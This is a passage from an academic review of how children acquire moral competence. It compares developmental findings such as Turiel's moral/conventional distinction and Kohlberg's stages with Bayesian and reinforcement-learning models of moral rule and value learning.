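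Critics doubt that people everywhere divide up rules in this way. Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) interviewed children and adults in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar and found that many of them regarded rules about food, dress and the conduct of widows as binding on everyone and not open to change. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that are disgusting or disrespectful but hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Poorer participants, especially in Brazil, often said such acts were wrong everywhere, even when they agreed no one was harmed.

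Turiel's side replied that beliefs about facts can explain the Indian findings. Someone who thinks that a widow injures her dead husband's spirit by eating fish is applying a rule against harm. This explanation works well for some of the Indian cases but badly for the flag case. Kelly, Stich and colleagues raised the opposite kind of objection in 2007. They found that adults were much more willing to accept the whipping of a sailor if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was legal, so the wrongness of an obvious harm seemed to depend on time and authority.

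The preschool results still hold, because they concern simple harms among children, but the objections undermine the assumption that seriousness, generality, independence of authority and harm always go together. A modeller should therefore test a machine on each of the four separately. A machine trained on life in Bhubaneswar should class some food rules with hitting.

### Kohlberg's stages

Older research credits four-year-olds with much less moral understanding. In work published in 1932, Jean Piaget told children about a boy who breaks fifteen cups by accident and another who breaks one while trying to steal jam. Younger children tended to call the first boy naughtier. Piaget thought that children first treat rules as fixed by adults, and come to understand fairness largely by dealing with one another as equals.

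Lawrence Kohlberg extended this work to adolescents, using stories without an easy answer. In the most famous, Heinz's wife is dying, a druggist is charging ten times what her medicine costs him to make, and Heinz, who has raised only half the price, thinks of stealing it. Kohlberg sorted the reasons that people gave into six stages:

1. Punishment and obedience. Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison.
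2. Exchange and self-interest. He should steal if he needs his wife and she would do the same for him.
3. Relationships and approval. A good husband would do it.
4. Law and social order. If everyone broke the law when it suited them, nobody could rely on it.
5. Social contract and rights. Laws exist to protect people, and a right to life comes before a right to property.
6. Universal principles. He should do whatever anyone would accept without knowing whether they would be Heinz, the druggist or the wife.

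Scorers largely disregard whether the person thinks that Heinz should steal. They compare each reason with model answers in a long manual and work out what share of the reasoning falls at each stage. If $p_i$ is the percentage at stage $i$, the overall score is

$$S = \sum_i i \, p_i$$

so a child who reasons 60% at stage 3 and 40% at stage 2 scores 260. The final manual left out stage 6 because the researchers had found so few people who reasoned that way.

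The order of the stages has held up fairly well. Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1983) followed a group of American boys for twenty years and found that they moved up without skipping a stage and rarely moved down. Snarey (1985) reviewed 45 studies in 27 countries and found the lower stages almost everywhere. Stage 5 was missing from the village societies the review covered, which either reflects something about those societies or means that the scheme treats the reasoning of educated city people as the highest form.

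Carol Gilligan made a related complaint in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Kohlberg had built his scheme on interviews with boys, and it ranked reasoning about care and relationships low. Her example was Amy, aged eleven, who said Heinz shouldn't steal because he might go to prison and leave his wife sicker than before. Amy thought the couple should talk to the druggist and find another way. This looks evasive by Kohlberg's standard, but Gilligan thought Amy saw a different problem, about how to keep people from abandoning each other. Later reviews gave little support to Gilligan's suggestion that the sexes differ. Walker's 1984 review found that males and females mostly scored alike on Kohlberg's measure, and later reviewers found only small differences in how much each talks of care. But her criticism of the scoring doesn't depend on a difference between the sexes.

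Turiel's objection matters more here. Kohlberg held that young children can't separate what is right from what authority demands, and that people fully separate morality from convention only at the higher stages, but the four-year-old already separates them. The findings conflict partly because the child has to give an argument about the Heinz story, which mixes law, property, marriage and a life, but judges one simple act at a time in the interview about hitting. Forbes and colleagues describe the alternative Turiel drew from his results, in which children develop moral, conventional and personal knowledge side by side from early on, rather than passing through convention on the way to morality.

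Both sets of results can be right if they measure different things. Kohlberg's interview measures how well someone can justify a verdict in a hard case, which takes years to learn. It would be a poor test of whether a machine has the moral competence of a four-year-old, because the machine might produce stage 5 justifications it had learned from text.

### Where it comes from

Researchers who agree on most of these findings still explain them differently. In *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core*, Woo, Tan and Hamlin (2022) argue that babies have simple abilities to make sense of helping, harm and fairness that do not rely wholly on learning. Their main argument is that very young infants cannot have absorbed adults' norms or worked out their own, so if such young infants already evaluate helpers, they must have some ability that later learning builds on. The researchers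 concede that even six-month-olds have often been helped or thwarted, so they emphasize studies of younger babies.

Heyes thinks the argument from age is weak because infants learn so much so fast. To show that a competence is inherited, she asks instead for evidence that it varies with genes, does not vary with experience, and goes beyond anything the child's surroundings could have taught. The newborn study, if it holds up, bears on the argument from age but doesn't supply this evidence.

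Constructivists such as Turiel and Smetana hold that children work out moral concepts for themselves from their dealings with other people. A child who is hit, or who hits and sees the other child cry, has direct evidence that hitting hurts. When she breaks a rule about snacks on the floor, the only consequence is that an adult objects. Constructivists think children distinguish moral from conventional rules because they learn about them through these different kinds of experience. Michael Tomasello's account centres on cooperation instead. He thinks that children first acquire sympathy and obligations towards particular partners, and only later norms that hold for everyone.

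Heyes suggests that morality may be a "gadget", her word for a way of thinking that children put together from older, inherited parts through contact with people who already have it, as they do with reading. If so, cultures could improve morality by passing on the versions that work, without genetic change. She poses this as a question and says she has so far failed to answer it.

Psychologists seldom separate learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. A child learns to recognise faces by looking at them, whether or not the people she sees can recognise faces themselves. She learns to read from people who can already read, and the competence passes from one person to another only in this second case. Similarly, a boy who cries when somebody hits him teaches a girl who sees it something about hitting, even if he has no moral opinions. A teacher who winces at the blow passes on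 a norm, even if she doesn't intend to. Heyes describes norms as leaking out of people in their emotional reactions and choice of words. She cites a study by Chalik and Rhodes in which parents read a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents, probably without noticing, mentioned fairness more often when explaining why members of the child's own group deserved help.

Each account implies a different model design. A modeller who believes in a moral core would build in a preference for helpers. A constructivist would give the learner playmates who react when hurt. To test Heyes's idea, a modeller would have to surround the learner with agents that already hold norms, then remove the norms but keep the agents' distress when hurt, and see which judgements the learner still makes.

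### What a model has to match

A machine that claims to explain how children acquire moral competence should be able to match four groups of facts.

- Order of acquisition. Helping and concern for victims appear in the second year, protests about broken rules between two and three, and judgements that hold against authority between three and four. Arguments about law and rights come much later. Only the infant end of this sequence is in serious doubt. A machine that could discuss the social contract before it could tell hitting from snacks would have the order backwards.

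- Characteristic errors. Young children often judge accidents by the damage. They also see rules where there are none: Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds who had watched a stranger do something once, for no stated reason, objected when a puppet did it differently. And they fall short of their own standards. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) found that children from three to eight all said that they should share stickers equally, but the younger ones kept more for themselves.

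- Amount and kind of input. This is the weakest part of the record. There is no figure for scoldings, apologies or tears comparable to the word counts. Heyes notes that one group dismissed explicit moral instruction as rare on the strength of a study of two children. She asks for less modelling and more observation of children at home and at school.

- Variation across cultures. Some of what children acquire is widespread and some is local, and a model should produce both when its surroundings change. Blake and colleagues (2015) let pairs of children in seven societies accept or refuse unequal shares of sweets. In all seven, children came to refuse a share smaller than their partner's. In only three did older children also refuse a share that was larger.

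## Moral learning as inference of rules and values

Children end up with moral rules more detailed than anything adults tell them. Some philosophers conclude that part of the detail must be innate. Others have tried to show that a child could learn it from a few examples by Bayesian inference, and have tested this in experiments and computer simulations.

### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the philosopher Susan Dwyer defend moral nativism, the view that moral knowledge is innate. They model their case on Noam Chomsky's argument for innate knowledge of grammar. In a review of Mikhail's 2011 book *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Phelan credits the comparison between moral knowledge and grammar to the philosopher John Rawls.

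One of the nativists' examples is a runaway train that will kill five people. Most people say that a bystander may throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but may not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Mikhail explains the difference with the principle of double effect, which forbids harming someone as a means to a good end but sometimes permits the same harm as a side effect. Few people can state this principle, and parents don't teach it. Dwyer made a similar point in 1999 about the moral/conventional distinction. Adults say "don't" both to a child who hits and to a child who eats on the floor, yet by age four children treat the two rules differently.

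The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus runs roughly like this:

1. Children come to draw fine distinctions between moral rules.
2. To learn these distinctions from experience, they would need particular evidence, such as hearing that a rule covers doing harm but not allowing it.
3. They seldom get this evidence.
4. So part of the structure of their moral knowledge is innate.

The evidence for premise 3 is thin. Researchers usually cite a 2008 study by Wright and Bartsch, which covered only two children. In linguistics, where the argument began, Pullum and Scholz concluded in 2002 that nobody had yet produced one well-supported example of it.

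### The size principle

The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepts that children know more than anyone tells them, but disputes premise 2. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that a child can use the examples she sees to work out how far a rule extends, because the absence of other kinds of example is also evidence.

Nichols illustrates the idea with dice. A friend has a four-sided die and an eight-sided one, picks one out of sight, and rolls 1, 4, 1, 2. Either die could have produced these numbers, but the four-sided die was 16 times as likely to produce them, since an eight-sided die would probably have shown a number above four in four rolls.

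For moral rules, let $h$ be a possible rule and $d$ the violations a child has seen. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $h$ after seeing them:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Suppose $h$ covers $|h|$ kinds of violation, and each example is equally likely to be any of them. Then each example that falls under $h$ has probability $1/|h|$, and $n$ such examples have probability

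$$P(d \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

If any example falls outside $h$, the probability is zero. It follows that each new example gives the most support to the smallest rule that fits all the examples, which is known as the size principle.

A girl who sees her teacher scold three children for dropping things on the floor could infer a narrow rule or a wide one. The narrow rule forbids dropping paper, peel, crusts or wrappers, which makes four kinds of violation. The wide rule also forbids walking past any of these when somebody else has dropped it, which makes eight. The three scoldings have probability $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$ under the narrow rule and $(1/8)^3 = 1/512$ under the wide one, a ratio of 8. If the girl thought both rules equally probable beforehand, she should now give the narrow rule a probability of 8/9. She can therefore infer that walking past a crust is probably allowed,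 although nobody has told her so. But if she later sees the teacher scold a child for doing that, she should reject the narrow rule.

The result depends on how the girl thinks the examples arose. If the teacher looks up only when she hears something fall, she would never scold anyone for walking past, whichever rule she had in mind. The three scoldings would then be equally probable under both rules, and the girl should stay undecided. The result also depends on what counts as a kind of violation. If walking past rubbish counts as one kind instead of four, the wide rule covers five kinds, the ratio falls to about 2, and the narrow rule gets a probability of only about two-thirds.

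In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols applies statistical learning to several other distinctions. Harms that people intend are a subset of those they foresee, so a child who sees adults condemn only intended harms has reason to infer a rule against intending harm. She would then have part of the principle of double effect without any innate moral grammar. Nichols also argues that children can learn to treat anything no rule forbids as permitted, because someone teaching them the rules would have mentioned a prohibition if there were one.

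In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) objects that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can answer that people complain about these too, so learners get examples showing that the rules cover more than intentional acts. The theory then depends on what children hear, which hardly anyone has recorded.

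### What people infer from examples

Nichols and his colleagues have tested whether people generalise in this way. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 experiments saw a single violation, in which someone brought about an outcome on purpose. From this they inferred a rule that prohibited producing the outcome but not allowing it.

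The size principle alone can't explain this result. In the rubbish example, one scolding raises the probability of the narrow rule only from 1/2 to 2/3, so people who settle on it after one example must have favoured it already. A nativist would say they were born with this preference. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire it by forming an overhypothesis, a generalisation about what a whole class of rules is like. Someone who draws a few marbles from each of several bags and finds that marbles from the same bag always match in colour will guess the colour of a new bag's marbles from just one. Similarly, people who have mostly learned rules about what one does will expect the next rule to be about that too. If this explanation is right, people who had grown up with rules about what one allows would favour the broader rule.

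Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults an island inhabited by two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and captioned each as breaking the rule. They then judged whether another member of that group, a member of the other group and a visitor would break the rule by wearing a ribbon. The experimenters varied the first group's share of the population. When that group is a small minority, four violators in a row from it would be a suspicious coincidence if the rule applied to everyone.

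| Share of the population in the violators' group | Answers restricting the rule to that group | Prediction of the size principle with equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 94% |
| 80% | 43% | 71% |

The middle column leaves out the 12% of trials on which people's answers didn't form an interpretable pattern. The last column is a simple calculation from four independent examples. The answers shift in the predicted direction, which is hard to explain if people automatically assume that any rule they see in a group belongs to that group alone. But the shift is much smaller than the calculated one. Partington and colleagues ran their own Bayesian analysis and found that people chose the inclusive rule more often than an unbiased learner would.

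A prior favouring inclusive rules would remove the mismatch, but researchers would need to test it on different people from the ones whose answers it was chosen to fit.

In *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, Fu (2023) doubts that people are Bayesians about morals. Fu cites a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which most people think that Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Fu also cites research suggesting that evidence against beliefs central to people's identity can strengthen those beliefs. These findings are evidence against adults handling moral evidence well, but they are weaker evidence about how a four-year-old learns a rule, because the child has no opinion to protect and isn't comparing probabilities in words.

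Partington and colleagues' experiment, which tested 120 children aged five to eight, is more of a problem for this account. The seven- and eight-year-olds used the statistics to judge whom the rule covered. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whichever group the violators came from, although their own statements of the rule showed some sensitivity to the evidence. Preschool children can reason about samples in other tasks. In a 2010 study by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, three- and four-year-olds who saw someone pick blue flowers out of a box of mostly red circles inferred that the person liked blue flowers. But nobody has shown that preschoolers use this ability to learn the scope of rules, and the four-year-old who stands by her judgment about hitting has already learned a good deal about scope.

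Nichols thinks people decide whether a moral claim is true everywhere by how much others agree about it. May compares this to a child in Australia who thinks July is a winter month everywhere until she notices people in films calling it summer. The experiments in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) indicate that people do use consensus in this way. A child who finds that every adult objects to hitting, while families differ about snacks, could conclude that only hitting is wrong everywhere. It doesn't follow that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and she has to learn that too. Every school she knows might make children raise their hands before speaking, and she could still think a teacher was free to drop the rule.

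### Inferring how much other people count

The rules in these experiments are prohibitions, but much of morality concerns how to weigh one person's interests against another's. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a program that learns to do this. The program has to represent a set of values, infer other people's values from their choices, and then form its own.

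The program represents values as a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. If $R_i$ is agent $i$'s own welfare, a selfish agent cares only about $R_i$. Other agents also count the welfare of others:

$$U_i = (1 - \gamma_i)\,R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,R_j$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is how much the agent cares about other people in general, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much it cares about person $j$. Nobody could learn a separate $\alpha_{ij}$ for every person they might meet, so the program derives it from a few principles:

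$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_{p} w_i^{p}\, f^{p}(i,j)$$

Each $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if the two people have a particular relationship and 0 otherwise, and $w_i^p$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to that relationship. There are five relationships: being family, belonging to the same group, having helped each other, belonging to the same cooperative community, and both being people. The agent also puts a weight on itself, and $\gamma_i$ is one minus that weight. The term $\phi_{ij}$ represents personal feelings about $j$ that the principles don't account for.

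Suppose a girl puts weights of 0.4 on herself, 0.3 on family, 0.2 on her group and 0.1 on people in general, so that $\gamma = 0.6$. She can give up a toy worth 2 to her and 5 to someone else. If that person is her sister, who belongs to both her family and her group, then $\alpha = 0.6$ and giving is worth $-0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 5 = 1$. Giving the toy to a classmate is worth 0.1, and giving it to a stranger is worth −0.5. The program makes her more likely to choose better options. At one setting of how strictly she follows her values, she would give the toy to her sister 73% of the time, to the classmate 52% and to the stranger 38%.

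To infer other people's values, the learner works backwards from their choices to the weights that probably produced them. It assumes that each person's weights vary around a group average, and uses hierarchical inference to estimate the average and the individual weights together. After watching several people in a village favour their brothers, it expects a villager it has not observed to do the same. It can see who is related and who belongs to which group, but has to work out from behaviour who has been helping whom.

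Knowing other people's weights doesn't give the learner any of its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners adopt values partly by external alignment, in which they move their weights towards those of the people they care about. The learner $L$ picks the weights that make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$-\sum_i \alpha_{Li} \sum_p \left(w_L^{p} - w_i^{p}\right)^2$$

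The learner may begin by caring only about its caregiver, and so adopt the caregiver's weights. If the caregiver values the whole group, the learner comes to value the other members and then learns from them too.

Copying can't explain how people come to hold values that nobody around them holds. The program explains this through internal alignment, in which learners adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a runaway slave. Huck's principles give Jim little weight, which conflicts with his affection, and he can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to people outside his group. Conversely, a learner who comes to hate one outsider may stop valuing outsiders in general.

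### What the simulations show

The simulated society has 20 agents in two groups. The learner sees mostly the choices of its own family and group, and no two choices are exactly alike. It soon estimates its own group's weights well but remains unsure about the other group's. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe this as learning from sparse data, although they show results after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observed choices. A learner strongly attached to its caregiver ends up with the caregiver's values, while a weakly attached one ends up near the group's average.

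Other simulations run over many generations and begin with agents who care mainly about family and group. If 25% of each generation form an attachment to somebody chosen at random, impartial values predominate after three generations. If agents form attachments mostly to those they already deal with, who tend to belong to their own group, the change takes about ten generations. Without internal alignment, values hardly change. A society that starts out impartial stays impartial even when its members form attachments mainly within their groups, because impartial principles already cover the people they grow fond of.

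Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their model only in simulations, which they call first attempts. They cite findings that fit the model but did not compare its results with data from children or adults. The test of inference was also easy, because the simulated agents chose by the same equations that the learner assumed they used. Real people may not weigh welfare in this way at all. The model shows how moral learning could work, and data on children's actual choices would be needed to show whether it does work that way.

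### Agents that infer shared norms

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan gave simulated agents the problem a newcomer to a society faces. Each agent pursues its own desires and assumes that most others follow a common set of norms, but it doesn't know what the norms are. It infers them from what the others do and refrain from doing.

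An observer inferring rules from an agent's behavior has to consider what the agent wants. An agent that walks past ripe apples might be obeying a rule against picking them, or it might not want one. If it is plainly hungry and walks past anyway, a rule becomes more likely. A child may reason similarly on seeing a boy who obviously wants a toy wait for his turn.

Newcomers learned the norms of an existing population. Groups whose members began with different beliefs about the norms also came to agree, because each agent acted on its current guesses and so gave the others evidence for them. The agents thereby maintained rules about sharing resources and compensating those who did work that benefited everyone. These agents all learn from one another, whereas Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' learners get their evidence from agents that have stopped learning.

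Assuming that most people follow shared norms is useful even when the assumption starts out false, because acting on it helps make it true. The same assumption could also sustain a pointless norm if each agent obeys only because the others seem to. Three-year-olds who take a stranger's single unexplained action for a rule are prone to something similar.

### Who supplies the hypotheses

All these learners choose among possibilities that somebody has given them. The girl in the rubbish example already distinguishes dropping from leaving, and the adults on the island had names for the two groups. Nichols's learner needs the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong before it can consider a rule against intentionally causing harm. Nichols admits that he doesn't explain where these concepts come from, and nativists reply that this is what they were asking. They add that they always claimed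 learning was an unlikely source of moral rules, so showing that it is a possible source doesn't refute them.

The reply is fair, but it narrows the nativists' claim. If a learner who has the concept of intention can infer from examples which rules depend on it, we need not suppose that the rules themselves are innate. And a child may need concepts like agent and cause just to understand what people are doing.

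Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write some concern for the welfare of others into the equations, and suggest that this concern is a universal part of human morality that nobody has to infer. They compare their proposal to the linguistic theory that children are born with the principles of grammar and learn only their language's settings. A learner of this kind would rate hitting as bad even if the teacher allowed it, because permission doesn't make it hurt less. But this result comes from the equations, and the program learns only how much each person's pain matters. The basic version doesn't cover eating snacks on the floor, where nobody's welfare is at stake. An appendix to the paper adds a penalty for breaking rules about acts. A modeller could then reproduce both of the girl's verdicts by treating hitting as a matter of welfare and snacks as a matter of rules, but this wouldn't explain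 how she came to distinguish the two.

### Knowing a rule and accepting it

An anthropologist can discover that a village forbids widows to eat fish without thinking it is wrong for them to do so. Fu points out that the participants in the island experiment were in the same position. They worked out the islanders' rule but did not have to adopt it or hold anyone to it. The rule was also about ribbons, so it may tell us little about moral rules.

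Fu thinks it is nearly impossible to test in a laboratory how people adopt and enforce norms. That seems too pessimistic, since the three-year-olds who protested in the daxing experiment were enforcing a norm. An experimenter could combine the two methods by showing children violations sampled from a small or a large group, then counting their protests when puppets from both groups break the rule.

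External alignment explains why a learner accepts some values and merely knows about others, and it makes acceptance depend on affection. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a punishment should therefore teach a child more when it comes from someone she loves than from a stranger. By the same reasoning, if a girl's mother regularly lets her hit a particular boy, the girl should infer that her mother gives his welfare little weight and, because she loves her mother, come to give it less weight herself. Permission from a stranger should have almost no effect. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison. Amish-Mennonite children said that hitting would be wrong even if God had made no rule against it, which suggests that some judgements hold even against the most respected authority. However, they were answering a hypothetical question and had not grown up with a God who permitted hitting.

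People who adopt the values of those they love can also reach the right verdict for a poor reason. A girl who thinks hitting is wrong because her mother does would have thought otherwise if her mother had. The fact that she got her values from her mother also doesn't establish whether they are justified.

### The order in which children learn

None of these studies tries to reproduce the timetable of moral development, and the evidence on that timetable only partly fits their models. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, note that psychologists typically describe children as paying less attention to outcomes and more to intentions as they grow older. A learner that began with no preference and saw adults condemn only intended harms would move the same way, from uncertainty towards the narrower rule. But young children don't seem uncertain.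 They often judge a clumsy child by the damage, and five- and six-year-olds applied the island rule to everyone. To reproduce this, a modeller would have to give the learner an initial preference for wide rules, whereas Ayars and Nichols's account requires people to acquire a preference for narrow ones. Perhaps children's preference shifts from wide rules to narrow ones as they learn more rules. Adults also scold children for accidents, which would be evidence for the wide rule for as long as the scolding continued.

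Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model fits children's development better, at least in outline. Its learner starts with a bond to one person and extends its concern outwards, much as Michael Tomasello thinks children do. Children also take years to weigh people's interests in the way their culture does, as one would expect if they were estimating the weights from experience. But the program can already reason about probability as well as an adult when it starts learning, so any delay comes from lack of evidence. A child's delay may come from poor memory, or from not yet understanding what other people want.

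May suggests that a failure of machines to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them might count against Nichols's account. As with other learning machines, a success would be more informative than a failure. Recordings of families talking at home provide some of the material needed for a success. If a learner had only the scoldings and excuses in those recordings and still came to treat rules about hitting differently from rules about snacks, that would show that premise 2 is false for the distinction that Dwyer thought nobody could learn.

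## Moral learning from reward, punishment and social sanction

Adults scold children for hitting and thank them for sharing, and other children leave them out when they spoil a game. Reinforcement learning models how children learn from these responses, whereas a learner that infers rules from examples can learn entirely by watching. Learning from reward and punishment may teach a child to stay out of trouble without teaching that hitting is wrong.

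### Two ways to learn from a penalty

In cached-value learning, the learner stores one number for each action and adjusts it after each result. If $V$ is the stored value of an action, $r$ the reward or penalty that has just followed it, and $\alpha$ a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The term $r - V$ is the prediction error, or how far the result differed from what the learner expected.

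Suppose a boy starts with a value of 0 for hitting, his learning rate is 0.1, and every blow brings a penalty of −10. After the first blow, the value is −1. After the second it is −1.9, and after the third −2.71. Each penalty changes the value less than the one before, because he increasingly expects it. After $n$ penalties the value is

$$V_n = -10\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n})$$

which is about −6.5 after ten.

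Now a friend suggests a pretend fight, in which nobody gets hurt and no adult objects. If the boy's brain stores pretend and real blows as the same action, the value is still −6.5 and he is reluctant to join in. Ten harmless blows would raise the value to about −2.3. But if he is too reluctant to try even one, he gets no new results to learn from and the aversion stays.

In planning, the learner works out what each action would lead to and how good or bad that would be. A boy who plans can see that a foam sword won't hurt anyone, so he joins in at once. Planning takes time and requires knowledge of how the world works. Burr and Keeling's *Building machines that learn and think about morality* illustrates the difference with the video game Frostbite. People who know the game can quickly adapt to a new goal, such as dying as fast as possible, while a program that has only learned which moves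 score points has great difficulty adapting. The paper also mentions a less demanding substitute for planning: using other people's emotional reactions as a rough guide to whether an action is acceptable.

### Harmful acts and harmful outcomes

In 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed that these two kinds of learning explain a conflict in people's moral judgements between aversion to harmful acts themselves and concern for outcomes. The aversion could come from cached values, which are attached to actions, and the concern for outcomes from planning, which is based on consequences. Crockett added a third system, which produces reflex-like withdrawal from anything that signals harm.

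In the runaway train case, planning favours both throwing the switch and pushing the man off the bridge, since either way one person dies instead of five. But people have been punished for pushing others since nursery school, so pushing has a low cached value, while hardly anyone has been punished for throwing a switch. This explanation competes with Shaun Nichols's, in which people infer a rule against intended harm from the cases that adults condemn. The two explanations predict different reactions to an act that looks violent but that the person knows is harmless. A cached aversion should still make the person reluctant to do it, even though a rule against intended harm doesn't apply.

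Cushman, Gray, Gaffey and Mendes had tested this in 2012. They asked people to perform pretend violent acts, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face, after telling them the acts were harmless. Participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress, more than when they watched someone else do the same things or when they performed equally strenuous actions that didn't look violent. If people had been reacting only to the thought of a victim, watching should have been about as stressful as doing. People with stronger reactions were also less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma.

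The experiment is good evidence that adults are averse to violent acts themselves, but weaker evidence that punishment caused the aversion. Presumably, few participants had ever been punished for shooting anyone, so the aversion must have spread from other acts, come from watching people's reactions, or had some other source. Burr and Keeling also warn against treating the two kinds of learning as simply habit and reason, since most tasks probably involve both to some degree.

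### When the teacher allows it

The four-year-old's answers about hitting and snacks provide a simple test of these learners.

Permission doesn't change the values stored in cached-value learning, so the learner remains reluctant to hit even when hitting is allowed. That seems right for hitting, but the same happens with eating on the floor. If ten penalties of −2 have given that action a value of about −1.3, the learner remains mildly reluctant to eat there even with permission. If every permitted blow wins a toy worth one point, the reluctance to hit also wears off, and the value of hitting becomes positive after the twentieth blow.

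A learner that plans will judge actions differently depending on which outcomes it counts. If it counts only penalties to itself, neither action is objectionable once permitted. If it also counts the other child's pain, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' program counted the welfare of others, hitting is still bad even with permission.

| | Hitting, with permission | Snack on the floor, with permission |
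|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Reluctant | Mildly reluctant |
| Planning, counting only its own penalties | Willing | Willing |
| Planning, counting other people's pain | Unwilling | Willing |
| The four-year-old | "Still wrong" | "All right" |

Only the third learner matches the child on both questions. Even then, the match is between the learner's choice and the child's judgement, and a modeller would need to explain how a child gets from assigning an action a low value to calling it "wrong".

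Defenders of reward learning can reply that children internalise sanctions. A girl who feels guilty when she hits someone is punished by her guilt even when no adult is watching. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* calls a norm intrinsically motivating when someone complies with it, and gets others to comply, as an end in itself. It suggests measuring intrinsic motivation by how little compliance depends on outside rewards. It also cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow social norms on condition that others who matter to them do so or approve.

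Internalised sanctions would explain why the girl doesn't hit when the teacher leaves the room. But she can also feel guilty about dropping crumbs. If permission removes her guilt about the crumbs but not about hitting, her guilt must already depend on what is wrong with each act. Penalties of different sizes don't explain that dependence.

### Values that don't depend on the learner's standpoint

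So a model based on reward learning needs an account of how other people's pain comes to matter to the learner. The philosopher Peter Railton thinks general-purpose learning can provide one. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) first sets out what would make learning moral, without choosing among moral theories. The learner's way of judging should be impartial, general, consistent and independent of appeals to special authority. It should also guide thought and action, and treat harm and benefit to anyone affected as relevant. The four-year-old's answer about hitting directly meets the condition on authority.

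Railton's analogy is a rat learning a maze. The rat represents places relative to itself, such as the turning on its left, but also forms a map of the maze that doesn't depend on where it is standing. When it rests, activity in its brain runs through routes in the maze, including some it has never taken, and begins to construct short cuts. When it reaches a junction, its brain activity briefly runs through the paths ahead. A rat that only stored values for turning left or right would not need the map or this activity.

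Railton claims that people form similar maps of their social surroundings, which represent how good or bad a person or an action is likely to be for those affected, whoever they are. Following the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, he thinks sympathy helps us form these maps. By simulating what it is like to be somebody else, we feel some of the effect of what happens to them. If Railton is right, children don't need an innate moral faculty, and they can come to reject norms that everyone around them accepts.

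Part of his evidence is research on infants, which the ManyBabies 4 study has since weakened. Toddlers' concern for people they have seen harmed supports his view better, though toddlers have had more time to learn it from adults.

The analogy also doesn't explain why a learner would count other people's pain against an action. The rat's map doesn't depend on where the rat is, but the food marked on it matters because this rat wants to eat. Likewise, a value in ordinary reinforcement learning predicts the reward that the learner itself will receive. A bully could have an excellent map of what hurts whom and use it to choose his victims, so learning what causes other people pain isn't enough to make that pain count against an action.

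In Railton's account the learner starts with sympathy, and he accepts that every learning system needs some unlearned dispositions. This is reasonable, since sympathy is much more general than an innate rule against hitting. But it means that reward learning produces impartial values only if sympathy supplies part of the reward. A modeller could test this by building a learner with simulated sympathy, removing the sympathy, and seeing which judgements remain.

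### Fairness and help in simulated worlds

The philosopher Julia Haas has proposed studying moral learning in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves from square to square and learns from reward. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes one in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. The proposal builds on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If they refuse, neither player gets anything.

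An agent can make fair offers in the Ultimatum Game without valuing fairness. If responders refuse anything below three pounds out of ten, an agent that learns only from its own profit will learn to offer three, because lower offers earn nothing. Researchers can test for this with the Dictator Game, in which the responder cannot refuse. The same agent would then learn to offer nothing. Forsythe and colleagues found in 1994 that people also gave less in this version, but many still gave something. Haas's proposal is mainly theoretical, and a gridworld agent would need to pass a test like this before it could count as a model of fairness.

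Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, devised a test that makes good behaviour more burdensome. Their example is a man who volunteers for a charity to impress a date. If he stops as soon as the date leaves, that is evidence of his motive. Even a sincere volunteer will quit if the shifts get long enough, but he should tolerate longer shifts than a man who is there to impress someone.

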